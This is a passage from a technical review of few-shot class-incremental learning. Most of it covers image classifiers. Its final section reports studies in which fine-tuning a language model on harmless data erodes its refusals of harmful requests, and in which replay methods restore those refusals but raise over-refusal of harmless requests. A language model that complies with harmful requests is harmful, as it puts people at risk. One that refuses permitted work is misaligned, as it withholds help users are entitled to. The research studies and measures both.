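The experiment also tested only one form of distillation, with its weight fixed at 1, and the ablation did not vary the learning rate. It shows that distillation did badly at these settings, but others have made the broader claim that distillation is not the preferred approach for few-shot updates. *Semantic-aware Knowledge Distillation for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2021) cites the study as showing this, and Tian, Li and colleagues (2023) reach the same conclusion in *A survey on few-shot class-incremental learning*. Distillation may not be essential with plentiful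 data either. Belouadah, Popescu and Kanellos (2020), in *A Comprehensive Study of Class Incremental Learning Algorithms for Visual Tasks*, got competitive results by fine-tuning with stored images and correcting the scores for class imbalance.

To find out whether the neural gas was worth its complexity, Tao and colleagues replaced the nodes with randomly chosen old pictures and penalised changes in their representations instead. These are the final accuracies on CIFAR-100:

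| Number stored | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pictures | 19.21% | 22.32% | 26.94% | 28.25% | 28.69% | 28.89% |
| Neural-gas nodes | 22.37% | 25.72% | 28.56% | 29.37% | 29.54% | 29.35% |

Nodes were better by about three points when the memory held 50 or 100 items, and by half a point when it held 1,600. These sizes are in items rather than bytes, and a node takes more space because it also stores a centre and variances. Past 400 items, extra anchors of either kind added almost nothing, so a shortage of anchors can't be the main reason for the low accuracy.

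### Distillation designed for few-shot updates

Later methods changed what the updated model has to match. *Semantic-aware Knowledge Distillation for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* attributes part of the problem to the new trainable weights that each session adds to the head. Its method maps images into a space of word vectors, so a new class's name supplies information that five images may lack.

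Dong, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Relation Knowledge Distillation*, preserve the relations between stored pictures. For three pictures with representations p, q and z, they compute the cosine of the angle at q:

A = [(p − q) · (z − q)] / (‖p − q‖ ‖z − q‖)

The loss is the change in A between the old and updated networks. If q is at (0, 0), p at (1, 0) and z at (0, 1), A is 0. Doubling all the distances leaves A at 0, but moving z to (1, 1) raises it to 0.71. The whole feature space can therefore grow or shift to fit new classes, as long as cats stay closer to dogs than to cars. It can also rotate, but then the head's old weight vectors no longer fit and the engineer has to refit them.

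Relation distillation started at 61.70% accuracy on miniImageNet and ended at 40.79%, with five stored pictures per class. A model without updates, which would get every new class wrong, would have ended at 37.0%, so the method's gain was small, about 3.8 percentage points.

Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning via Class-Aware Bilateral Distillation*, take that 40.79% as one of their comparisons and go considerably further. They argue that ordinary distillation copies the model from the previous session, which has already overfitted its own few-shot classes. Their solution is to distil from the original base model as well. The target logits are

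ẑ = ρ · z_base + (1 − ρ) · z_previous

ρ is 1 for pictures from base classes. For a picture from a new class, a small network sets ρ based on how similar the class is to the base classes, so the base model has more influence when the similarity is greater.

The classifier has two branches that share their early layers. The base branch is frozen, and the other trains only its last block of layers. In both branches, a new class's weight vector starts as its prototype. A small network sets how much each branch contributes to the prediction for a given image. The distillation loss covers old and new classes together, so it also penalises a uniform drop in the old classes' logits.

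These are the results after eight sessions on miniImageNet, with one stored picture per class. The harmonic accuracies and the last row are calculated from the published figures:

| Version | All classes | Base classes | New classes | Harmonic accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen base branch | 48.97% | 72.50% | 13.68% | 23.0% |
| Distillation from the previous model | 45.33% | 54.33% | 31.50% | 39.9% |
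| Distillation from the base model | 50.83% | 68.08% | 24.95% | 36.5% |
| Distillation from both | 51.47% | 66.15% | 29.45% | 40.8% |
| Both, with the two branches combined | 52.22% | 67.83% | 28.80% | 40.4% |
| No update | 44.79% | 74.65% | 0% | 0% |

Ordinary distillation still has lower average accuracy than a frozen network, as Tao and colleagues' account would predict. But its final accuracy is 45.33%, compared with 18.69% in their experiment on the same dataset. The later experiment used a stronger base model, trained fewer layers and gave new classes a better starting point. It also used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundredth of theirs, for the same number of steps, and still recognised 31.5% of new-class pictures. Few-shot learning therefore does not require a large learning rate when the new weight vectors start near the right values.

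Whether the full method solves the problem depends on how much base-class accuracy the engineer will accept losing. It more than doubles the frozen branch's accuracy on new classes but loses 4.7 points on base classes. Its harmonic accuracy is hardly better than that of ordinary distillation. Most of its advantage is that it loses far less accuracy on base classes, though it also gains slightly less on new ones. The trade-off was better on the bird images, where the network had first trained on ImageNet. New-class accuracy was 49.5%, compared with 28.8% for a simple baseline that compares class averages by angle, and base-class accuracy was about a point higher.

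Zhao and colleagues found that storing images improved accuracy on miniImageNet only slightly, from 50.49% with class averages instead of images to 53.39% with five images per class. Training more of the network also made little difference. Accuracy was 51.34% when all the layers could change and 49.96% when none could.

Mahmoodi, Moghadam and colleagues (2025), in *Flashbacks to Harmonize Stability and Plasticity in Continual Learning*, also use two models as targets, but for the opposite reason. They argue that most continual-learning methods protect old knowledge but hinder new learning. They first train a temporary model quickly on the new data, then train the old model to stay close to both the temporary model and its own earlier version. This raised average accuracy by up to 4.91 points in class-incremental tests with plentiful data. With five pictures per class, the temporary model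 would probably overfit, and the final model would copy its mistakes.

Unlabelled pictures could address the shortage more directly, because distillation needs only the old model's outputs, not labels. Li and Hoiem suggested keeping a set of unlabelled pictures to represent the old tasks. Tian and colleagues describe a 2021 method that adds 50 unlabelled pictures to each few-shot session, and *Uncertainty-Aware Distillation for Semi-Supervised Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2023) combines such pictures with distillation. A phone may already hold thousands of them. The classifier could record its outputs on the owner's photos before learning about pots, and the photos would not have to leave the phone. However, the update would also preserve the old model's mistakes on those photos, and it would protect the model's behaviour only on the kinds of pictures the owner has taken.

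## Frozen networks with added class prototypes

Keeping the network fixed avoids most of the difficulties of few-shot training on a phone. The engineer trains the feature extractor on the base classes and then freezes it. Each new class is represented by an added prototype, the average representation of its few pictures. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Divide and Conquer*, describe freezing the extractor as the mainstream approach to few-shot class-incremental learning.

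Adding a pot class to the photo album this way takes five runs through the network and averaging the results. With ResNet18, the phone stores 512 more numbers for the new prototype. The order in which the owner adds classes doesn't affect the final classifier, and deleting the pot prototype restores the old classifier exactly.

### The cosine classifier

Many methods compare a new picture x with each class's prototype p_c by angle:

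cos(f(x), p_c) = f(x) · p_c / (‖f(x)‖ ‖p_c‖)

The classifier chooses the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the input's feature vector. Unlike a dot product, cosine similarity does not depend on the length of the class's vector, which can otherwise favour classes with more training data.

During base training, the logits are the cosines multiplied by a scale s, often around 30. Without the scale, if 60 class vectors were spread as far apart as possible and an image matched its own class perfectly, the softmax would give that class a probability of only about 4.5%.

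A prototype made from five pictures is imprecise. If representations scatter around the true centre of a class with a typical distance of 1, the average of K of them lies about 1/√K from that centre, which is 0.45 for five pictures and 0.045 for 500.

Roy, Park and colleagues (2024) used the plain version of this design as their baseline in *A Bag of Tricks for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell from 70.05% on the 60 base classes to 43.77% on all 100 classes after eight five-shot sessions. A model that never added a class would have ended at 42.03%. The baseline therefore forgot little, but the new prototypes added less than two points.

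### How an old answer changes when no weight does

Adding a class prototype can change the classifier's answers on old inputs even when the network is frozen. Suppose a photo of a bowl has a cosine similarity of 0.80 with the bowl prototype and 0.71 with the next closest, cup. The classifier answers "bowl". If the owner then adds a pot prototype that has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the same photo, the answer becomes "pot", although the weights and old prototypes are unchanged.

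When class prototypes are added to a frozen network, an old photo either keeps its label or gets the label of a new class, because comparisons between old classes, such as bowl and cup, always come out the same. A misclassified photo from an old class can never become correct, since it already matched another old class better than the right one. The fall in accuracy on the old classes therefore equals the negative flip rate.

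Such flips can be rare. The frozen branch in Zhao and colleagues' experiment lost only about two points on the base classes, and most of its errors were on the new ones. Base training teaches the extractor to separate bowls from cups and dogs, but not to keep the details that separate a pot from a bowl, so many pot photos end up closer to the bowl prototype than to the pot prototype.

### Calibrating the prototypes

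Prototype calibration moves the prototypes to reduce this confusion. According to *Unlocking Prototype Potential* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the 2023 method TEEN blends each new prototype with those of related base classes and needs no training.

Calibration moves the pot prototype closer to the class that pots are confused with, which can fix some errors but introduce others. Suppose the representations are directions on a circle, with the bowl prototype at 0° and the pot prototype at 60°. The boundary between them is at 30°, so a pot photo at 25° is classified as a bowl. If calibration moves the pot prototype to 40°, the boundary moves to 20° and the classifier gets this photo right, but it now misclassifies a bowl photo at 22° as a pot.

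Jiang and colleagues found that TEEN had lower average accuracy over the few-shot sessions than the same base model with plain prototypes. They attribute this to overfitting to the few samples. But TEEN blends prototypes without training on those samples, so the shifted decision boundaries are at least as likely a cause.

A base-class prototype normally averages hundreds of pictures, so it is much more precise than a new-class prototype. Peng and colleagues reduce this advantage by building each base prototype from only the five pictures nearest the class average. On CIFAR-100, with a network trained by ordinary cross-entropy, this raised final accuracy on new classes from about 17% to 21% and lowered it on base classes from about 67% to 63%.

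### Reserving room for later classes

Calibration cannot recover details that the extractor has discarded, so forward-compatible training changes the base session to leave embedding space for classes added later.

The method by Peng and colleagues, called ALICE, borrows a loss from face recognition, where systems also have to recognise people who were not in the training data. It subtracts a margin m from the cosine of the correct class before applying the softmax:

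L = −log [exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) / (exp(s(cos θ_y − m)) + Σ exp(s cos θᵢ))]

Here θ_y is the angle to the correct class and the sum runs over the others. ALICE uses s = 30 and m = 0.4. Suppose a picture has a cosine of 0.8 with its own class and 0.5 with the only other class. Without the margin, the loss is about 0.0001, so training has almost nothing left to correct. The margin raises the loss to about 3, so training continues until the pictures of each class form a tight cluster far from the others.

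ALICE makes three more changes. It places two extra layers between the extractor and the head during base training and discards them afterwards, so that the extractor becomes less specialised in the base classes. It trains on two copies of each picture with different crops and colours. It also blends pictures from different base classes and treats each pair of classes as a new class, which adds 1,770 artificial classes to the original 60.

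The table gives CIFAR-100 accuracy after eight five-shot sessions. Peng and colleagues report average and harmonic accuracy, from which the last two columns follow approximately:

| Base training (each row adds to the one above) | All classes | Base classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, balanced prototypes | 46.2% | 63% | 21% |
| Angular margin instead of plain cross-entropy | 49.5% | 72% | 15% |
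| Extra layers, later discarded | 49.5% | 59% | 35% |
| Two altered copies of each picture | 51.3% | 59% | 40% |
| Blended classes (full ALICE) | 54.1% | 62% | 43% |

The margin alone lowered accuracy on the new classes. Tight clusters leave empty space, but images of new classes do not necessarily fall in it. The discarded layers more than doubled new-class accuracy but lowered base-class accuracy by 13 points, while average accuracy stayed at 49.5%. An engineer who looked only at the average would have missed both changes. Peng and colleagues did not use blending on the bird images because it blurred the small differences between species.

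Other methods reserve positions for future classes. FACT, a 2022 method, places virtual prototypes among the base classes during training. Neural-collapse classifiers go further and fix the class vectors before training. They are named after a pattern observed in long training runs, where each class's representations shrink towards a single point and the points spread out evenly. K unit vectors are most evenly spread when every pair has a dot product of −1/(K − 1), which gives an angle of 120° for three classes and about 90.6° for 100. The engineer can reserve 100 such directions, train the 60 base classes towards 60 of them, and keep 40 for classes added later.

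But the extractor still determines where pot pictures go. *Divide and Conquer* points out that space reserved in advance is difficult to align with classes that did not yet exist, and that virtual classes may not resemble the real ones. Its method keeps the extractor frozen but trains a small extra module on the new classes.

Roy and colleagues tested several of these ideas together. They first added a contrastive loss, which pulls pictures of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. They then assigned evenly spread prototypes to the base classes, and finally added heavily altered pictures as extra classes. Final accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 43.77% to 51.65%. The full method reached 71.5% on base classes and 21.9% on new ones, and the reported gains imply that the baseline reached about 66% and 11%, respectively. Reserving room improved accuracy on both groups, but accuracy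 on new classes was still nearly 50 points lower than on base classes.

To narrow the gap, they froze only a subnetwork that was sufficient for the base classes and fine-tuned part of the rest on each session's new pictures. New-class accuracy rose by 11.1 points, and overall accuracy rose to 58.12%. These figures imply that base accuracy also rose, to about 75%, which is surprising for an update that used no old pictures. The same fine-tuning without the changes to base training ended at 37.34%, below the frozen baseline.

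### Beating the "upper bound"

These methods beat the joint-training result that Tao and colleagues treated as an upper bound in 2020. On the bird dataset, joint training ended at 35.60% accuracy, while Roy and colleagues' plain frozen baseline reached 59.88% and their version with reserved room reached 62.18%.

Joint training did badly because the new classes have so few pictures. On the birds, the new species supply about 14% of the training pictures and half of the test. On CIFAR-100, the new classes supply 200 of 30,200 training pictures, or 0.7%, and 40% of the test. A network can therefore greatly lower its average training loss while learning almost nothing about the new classes. With prototypes, each class gets one vector, however many pictures it has. When Shi and colleagues corrected joint training for this imbalance, it did about as well on the birds as the frozen networks. Much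 of the frozen networks' apparent advantage over the upper bound therefore came from comparing them with uncorrected joint training.

In *Selective Backpropagation for Efficient Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, Khan, Al-Atrash and Ayub (2026) replayed every old CIFAR-100 picture in each session. The network ended at 50.5% accuracy, below ALICE's 54.1%. When they froze the extractor after the base session and retrained only a small head on all the pictures, accuracy rose to 53.0%. More than half of this improvement probably came from a better start, since the frozen version began with 84.0% on the base classes and the first with 81.42%.

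A real upper bound would have to train on a full set of pictures for the new classes as well as the old.

### How much the extractor learns after the first session

Kim and Han (2023) included such a bound in *On the Stability-Plasticity Dilemma of Class-Incremental Learning*. They studied ordinary class-incremental learning, where every class has plentiful data, and asked whether methods that update the extractor improve it.

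Researchers trained ResNet18 on 500 ImageNet classes and then on five more groups of 100, keeping 20 images from each earlier class. After each stage, they froze a copy of the feature extractor and trained a new classifier on it using the full data for all 1,000 classes. Using the full data would be unfair in a comparison of methods, but here it separates the quality of the features from the faults of the original classifier. If the extractor had learned from the later classes, the new classifier trained on its final version should score higher than the one trained on its first.

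The last column shows the accuracy of each method's final model with its own classifier. The oracle trains on all the data for all classes so far.

| Method | First extractor, retrained classifier | Last extractor, retrained classifier | Final model as trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with stored pictures | 60.4% | 52.2% | 31.5% |
| iCaRL | 61.8% | 53.9% | 17.2% |
| LUCIR | 62.1% | 62.8% | 41.0% |
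| SSIL | 62.5% | 63.5% | 59.8% |
| POD | 62.9% | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| AANet | 62.5% | 62.8% | 43.3% |
| AFC | 62.9% | 62.9% | 59.0% |
| Expandable representations | 60.0% | 66.9% | 63.8% |
| Frozen extractor | 62.9% | 62.9% | 60.5% |
| Oracle | 60.4% | 70.8% | 70.8% |

Fine-tuning and iCaRL damaged their features. Training on 500 further classes with full data barely improved the extractors of the five methods from LUCIR to AFC, which use distillation or restrict changes to the network. Their scores changed by between −0.3 and +1.0 points. The oracle gained 10.4 points, so a much larger improvement was possible. Its accuracy on the first 500 classes also rose as it trained on the others, so new classes can improve the recognition of old ones.

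The table also shows that some of the forgetting occurs in the classifier rather than in the features. LUCIR's last extractor supports 62.8% accuracy with a good classifier, but only 41.0% with LUCIR's own classifier.

Kim and Han checked the result for separate groups of classes. With LUCIR and AANet, accuracy on a group rose slightly when the network trained on that group and fell back during later stages. With AFC, accuracy barely changed at any stage.

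They also compared the representations directly, using centred kernel alignment (CKA). For a batch of pictures, let X and Y hold the representations from the old and the new network, one row per picture. The matrices K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ contain the dot products between every pair of pictures. CKA is the cosine between these two matrices after both are centred and treated as long vectors. It equals 1 if the pictures stand in the same relations to one another in both networks. Rotating all representations together leaves XXᵀ unchanged, so it does not affect CKA, but it does count towards the representation drift that Sheng and Lu measured.

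CKA between the first and last networks was high in the early layers even for plain fine-tuning, which mainly changed the later layers. AFC kept it high in every layer. Kim and Han also plotted both networks' representations of pictures from five classes in the final group, using t-SNE, which draws high-dimensional points on a plane so that neighbours stay close. For AFC, AANet, POD and LUCIR, the points from the two networks mostly overlapped, although only the last network had trained on those classes.

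If the extractor barely changes, an engineer may as well freeze it. Kim and Han froze it and trained only new class vectors, for about ten passes per stage, without storing old images. This reached 60.5%, better than every earlier method in the table except expandable representations. They presented the result as a warning about the field's metrics, since a model with a static extractor can rank highly.

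Expandable representations add a whole new extractor at each stage and freeze the old ones. The method gains 6.9 points this way, but after five updates each picture has to pass through six networks. Copying only the last block of layers cut the computation by about 65% and raised the last extractor's score to 68.4%.

This finding is a weaker criticism of few-shot methods. Kim and Han's networks had full training sets for 500 new classes but failed to benefit from them. A session with 25 pictures provides much less data for improving an extractor, so freezing it loses less potential improvement.

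### When new classes differ from the base classes

Frozen networks lose more accuracy when the new images are unlike the old ones. Khan and colleagues trained networks on 60 miniImageNet classes and then added 200 bird species, with five images of each. FACT's accuracy fell from 79.20% to 22.57%. It would have scored 18.3% if it had kept its accuracy on the base classes and recognised no birds.

Their own method, selective backpropagation, updates a small part of the extractor. It divides each layer's parameters into three groups. One holds what the network learned in earlier sessions and stays frozen. A second, about 1% of the network, trains on the current session. The third is reserved for later sessions. The method gives this group new random values in every pass over the data so that the network cannot come to depend on it. Without these resets, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 82.57%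 to 1.88% in the first few-shot session. The classifier is again a set of prototypes.

On CIFAR-100, selective backpropagation ended at 57.9% and took 14 minutes to train, compared with 11 for plain fine-tuning. On miniImageNet, it reached 54.1%, slightly below ALICE's 55.7%.

In the bird test, selective backpropagation ended at 38.57%, ahead of ALICE at 31.88%. Khan and colleagues take this as evidence against frozen extractors, but their network also started almost 12 points higher on the base classes. Compared with a model that keeps its starting accuracy and learns no new birds, selective backpropagation gained about 21 points, ALICE 17 and FACT 4. The gap between the two frozen methods, ALICE and FACT, is much larger than the gap between ALICE and selective backpropagation. How the base model was trained seems to have mattered more than whether it stayed frozen.

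The longest experiment began with 600 base classes from ImageNet, followed by 80 sessions that each added five more. Accuracy fell from 72.45% to 39.08% with selective backpropagation, while three competing methods ended between 12.9% and 18.4%. A model left unchanged after the base session would have ended at 43.5%, higher than all four methods.

### Pre-trained vision models

Since about 2022, many researchers have started from an existing vision transformer pre-trained on millions of images. Roy and colleagues' frozen baseline ended at 32.14% accuracy when its transformer was trained only on the CIFAR-100 base classes, and at 50.14% when the same architecture was pre-trained on ImageNet. Their full method reached 69.72% with the pre-trained transformer.

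*Adaptive Additive Parameter Updates of Vision Transformers for Few-Shot Continual Learning* (Stein, Mahyari and colleagues, 2025) adapts a vision transformer with small additive updates. In the transformer's attention layers, three weight matrices determine how the patches of a picture exchange information. The method keeps each matrix W frozen and trains an addition ΔW, so that the layer uses W + ΔW. The additions start at zero, and all 12 layers share the same three, which total about 1.8 million weights, or 2% of the network. They are trained only in the base session. After that, the whole network is frozen, and each new class is represented by a prototype. On the bird images, accuracy fell from 88.41% to 84.26% over ten sessions.

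Prompt methods freeze the weights and train a few extra vectors that the transformer processes together with the image patches. Jiang and colleagues tested two of these methods on the bird images and found that training the prompts in the few-shot sessions improved accuracy little over the base model with plain prototypes. They suspect that the accuracy comes mainly from pre-training.

Their own approach freezes the network and tunes the prototypes. Each one becomes

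p_c = average representation + class offset + task offset

where training adjusts both offsets, and a small network turns the vector shared by a session's classes into a separate task offset for each class. With DINOv2, a transformer pre-trained on unlabelled photographs, this ended at 85.10% on the birds. Without the offsets, it ended at 83.31%. The offsets had already added 3.7 points in the base session, and base classes make up half of the final test. If that gain lasted, it would account for the entire 1.8-point difference at the end, and the offsets for new classes would have contributed nothing on average.

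High accuracy on "new" classes means less if pre-training included those classes, as when a network trained on ImageNet is tested on miniImageNet. Stein and colleagues report that accuracy on this benchmark fell only from 98.13% to 96.84% for a network trained on the standard 1,000 ImageNet classes. This network beat a version pre-trained on a larger collection, which they call more powerful and which did better on the bird images. They attribute this to a better match with miniImageNet, but training on labelled examples of the test classes would produce the same pattern.

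For this reason, Khan and colleagues trained their networks from scratch. Another solution is to measure what the model knew beforehand. CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, can classify a photo by comparing its representation with those of the class names, before it sees any labelled example. Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, report this zero-shot accuracy beside the results after training. The figures are final accuracies over all classes, with CLIP frozen throughout:

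| Dataset | Class names only | Class averages | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 71.4% | 76.6% | 84.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 77.3% | 74.6% | 83.1% |
| Birds | 63.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% |
| Aircraft models | 18.5% | 47.9% | 64.6% |

Before any training in these experiments, CLIP correctly classified 71.4% of the CIFAR-100 test images, more than selective backpropagation did after all its training. The gain from learning is the difference between the columns, about 13 points for CIFAR-100 and 46 for aircraft.

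TAP combines the class names with the average of each class's representations and their covariance, which describes the directions in which the class varies. It can therefore assign a picture to a class even if the picture lies far from the prototype, as long as the class varies a lot in that direction. These experiments used full training sets. Five pictures of a class show variation in at most four directions in CLIP's 512-dimensional space, so in a few-shot session TAP would have to rely almost entirely on the covariance it pools across classes.

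The owner of the photo album loses nothing if the network was pre-trained on pictures of pots. Pots are common in web photographs, and pre-training probably gives the phone better features for them than any few-shot method could. A factory that needs to recognise a new kind of scratch is closer to the aircraft case, where CLIP had learned little beforehand and the prototypes needed many more than five pictures to reach even 47.9%.

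## The same methods applied to safety training in language models

Companies that offer a language model often let customers fine-tune it on their own data. Suppose a tutoring company fine-tunes a model on 5,000 solved maths problems. The updated model is better at maths, but it may also answer harmful requests that it used to refuse, even though the maths problems had nothing to do with them. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) treats these lost refusals as catastrophic forgetting and tests whether continual-learning methods can prevent them.

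### Safety training as the first task

In this account, the first task is safety training on a dataset D_safe, which takes the model from its pretrained parameters θ₀ to θ_safe. The customer's dataset, D_user, is the second task and takes the model from θ_safe to θ*. The provider wants the model to learn from D_user while keeping

L_safe(θ*) ≈ L_safe(θ_safe)

where L_safe is the average loss on the safety examples. Plain fine-tuning minimises only the loss on D_user, so nothing stops L_safe from rising.

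Preserving safety training is easier than the photo album case in two ways. The model's vocabulary stays the same, so no new outputs compete with the old ones. The provider also runs the training and owns the safety data, so it can replay as much of that data as it wants. But the model also has to refuse kinds of harmful requests that D_safe may not include, so a low L_safe is only indirect evidence of safety.

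*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) argues that replay and elastic weight consolidation (EWC) were designed to retain learned tasks, and that preserving alignment is a different problem.

The cause of the damage is also uncertain. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, 2023) fine-tuned two chat models on harmless data, then sent them 330 harmful instructions. GPT-4 rated each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the share that scored 5. After one pass over Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, this share rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on Dolly, another harmless dataset, raised it to 12.1% and 23.9%, respectively. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports the same kind of damage in newer models after training on school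 maths problems.

Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations. The models may have forgotten their safety training, or being helpful may conflict with being harmless, so that thousands of helpful examples teach a model to comply in general. If the second explanation is right, a method that protects refusals may also preserve unwanted ones.

### The experiment

Alssum and colleagues started from three pretrained models, LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B, and did the safety training themselves with 10,000 examples from the public dataset WildJailbreak. Half were harmful requests with detailed refusals, and half were harmless requests that looked harmful, which they included to discourage over-refusal.

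They then fine-tuned each safety-trained model on a single task. For LLaMA-2-7B, they ran separate experiments with 5,000 maths problems (GSM8K), 5,000 film-review sentences to classify as positive or negative (SST2), and 10,000 Python programming exercises. They trained for three passes over the data, in batches of five.

The researchers used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which here adds the product of two thin trainable matrices, B and A, to the frozen weight matrix. At their setting, a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix gets about 66,000 trainable weights instead of 16.8 million. This restriction alone did not protect the model's refusals.

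Attack success was the average result on three sets of harmful requests (AdvBench, DirectHarm and HEx-PHI), and another language model judged the replies. The replay methods stored safety examples equal in number to 5% of the customer's data, or 250 for the maths task.

Most of the methods carry over with little change, but distillation works differently here. Instead of matching output probabilities, it penalises changes in the last layer's representations of the customer's own examples:

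L = L_user + β · average of ‖h(x) − h_safe(x)‖²

Here h(x) and h_safe(x) are the representations in the updated and the safety-trained model. The penalty uses no harmful requests at all.

Alssum and colleagues also tested model merging, which combines weights after training. They used MagMax, which compares how far each weight has moved from its pretrained value after each of the two tasks and keeps the larger movement. Suppose a weight starts at 0.10, moves to 0.16 in safety training and falls back to 0.13 in maths training. The movements from the start are 0.06 and 0.03, so MagMax keeps the first and restores the weight to 0.16. But if maths training had taken the weight to 0.02, its movement of −0.08 would be larger in magnitude, and MagMax would discard the change from safety training.

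These are the results for LLaMA-2-7B after training on harmless data. "Attack" is the attack success rate, and "score" is accuracy on the task that the customer wanted:

| Method | Maths: attack | Maths: score | Reviews: attack | Reviews: score | Code: attack | Code: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 6.2% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | 1.6% | 92.2% | 8.7% | 8.5% |
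| Model merging | 16.0% | 22.8% | 2.2% | 90.4% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Distillation | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.1% | 94.5% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 1.6% | 95.4% | 0.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.7% | 94.4% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2% | 22.0% | 0.2% | 87.3% | 0.0% | 20.1% |

Refresh Learning is a form of replay that makes the model partly unlearn before each training step. All three methods that store safety examples kept attack success below 2% on every task.

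It is hard to judge from these figures how much the methods reduce new learning. The maths test had 500 questions, so a score of 22% has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, and the gap between DER and plain fine-tuning is only 2.8 points. The table also doesn't give the model's maths score before the update. If that score had been 10%, DER's gain would have been about a fifth smaller than plain fine-tuning's.

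A-GEM did far better on safety training than on image classes, where it did barely better than using no protection. Holding the loss on stored examples steady may be enough for safety training, because the model already refuses harmful requests and doesn't have to distinguish new classes from old ones.

EWC did poorly in two ways. On maths it learned almost as much as plain fine-tuning, but the model then answered 44.8% of the harmful requests. On code the model kept most of its refusals, but its score fell from 20.7% to 8.5%. If the penalty strength was the same for both tasks, it was too weak for maths and too strong for code. A provider that receives a different dataset from every customer would have to retune the penalty for each one.

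Distillation's success is more surprising, because its penalty covers only maths problems. The penalty probably limits changes to the network in general, including those that would weaken refusals. This would also explain why distillation had the lowest maths score. It fell further behind on Mistral-7B, where it scored 36.6% on maths, compared with 49.8% for plain fine-tuning and 48.2% for DER.

### Over-refusal, buffer size and contaminated data

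Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal on three sets of harmless requests that look harmful. After maths training, the model declined 1.3% of them with plain fine-tuning, 3.0% with distillation and 14.4% with DER. They suggest that replaying safety data makes a model more sensitive to anything resembling a harmful request. But they don't report the over-refusal rate before the update. DER trains the model to reproduce its earlier logits, so it may instead have preserved over-refusal that plain fine-tuning removed.

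A much smaller buffer worked almost as well. Reducing DER's buffer from 250 safety examples to 50, or 0.5% of the original safety training set, raised the attack success rate from 2.3% to 3.5% and the maths score from 20.8% to 21.8%.

The over-refusal and buffer results appear to come from runs in which 10% of the customer's data was harmful, because the attack success rates published with them match those from such runs. Over-refusal could be different after training on entirely harmless data.

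In those contaminated runs, replay kept attack success low even when 30% of the data was harmful, but with distillation it reached 55.6% at a 20% share.

Distillation's attack success rates are identical for clean and 10%-contaminated data on all three tasks, and so are its maths and review scores. Only its code scores differ, with one at 18.9% and the other at 18.3%. This is odd because contamination raised attack success on every task for DER and A-GEM. Some of the distillation figures may therefore come from the same runs, in which case either the 2.7% figure after harmless maths training or the method's apparent resistance to mild contamination is unreliable.

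### A large update to a lightly trained model

None of these updates was few-shot. Three passes over 5,000 examples in batches of five take 3,000 training steps, while three passes over five examples would take three steps. The experiments also updated each model only once, and the largest model had 7 billion parameters.

The damage from plain fine-tuning may be unusually large because these models learned to refuse from only 10,000 supervised examples. Commercial chat models get much more extensive safety training. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on the same kind of maths problems, and its attack success rate rose only from 1.5% to 7.6%. The tests and training settings differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but 66.0% is probably a poor guide to what happens when a customer fine-tunes a finished chat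 model.

### Stored refusals or stored logits

A later experiment applied several updates in a row to finished chat models. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on code completion, summaries of German news, and science questions, with 5,000 examples of each. They replayed 350 harmful and 150 harmless requests during every update.

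They separated two things that a replay buffer can do:

L = L_task + β · L_answers + α · L_logits

L_answers is the cross-entropy on the stored answers, which are refusals for harmful requests and helpful replies for harmless ones. L_logits is the squared difference between the model's current logits and those of the original chat model. Plain replay uses only L_answers, DER uses only L_logits, and DER++ uses both.

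The table gives averages over three orderings of the tasks. The last two columns are over-refusal rates on an easier and a harder set of harmless requests:

| Model and method | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral before the updates | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Plain replay | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
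| DER | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| DER++ | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama before the updates | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| Plain replay | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| DER | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
| DER++ | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

DER prevented most of the change in both models. This helped preserve Llama's refusals of harmful requests, but Llama also continued to decline nearly three quarters of the harder harmless requests. Mistral answered about half of the harmful requests before the updates, and DER kept it close to that level. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment, DER reached 0.5% because it was copying a model that had just learned to refuse.

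Plain replay is better understood as additional safety training, because it made Mistral far safer than it had been before the updates. However, the model also declined two thirds of the harder harmless requests. Filling the replay buffer with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests reduced this over-refusal by 11 to 15 points in the two orderings tested, but raised attack success by 1 to 6 points.

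None of the replay methods visibly slowed new learning. Mistral's average score on code completion was between 53.2 and 54.1 with every method, including plain fine-tuning. A customer who checked only the task score would not have noticed the differences in the table.

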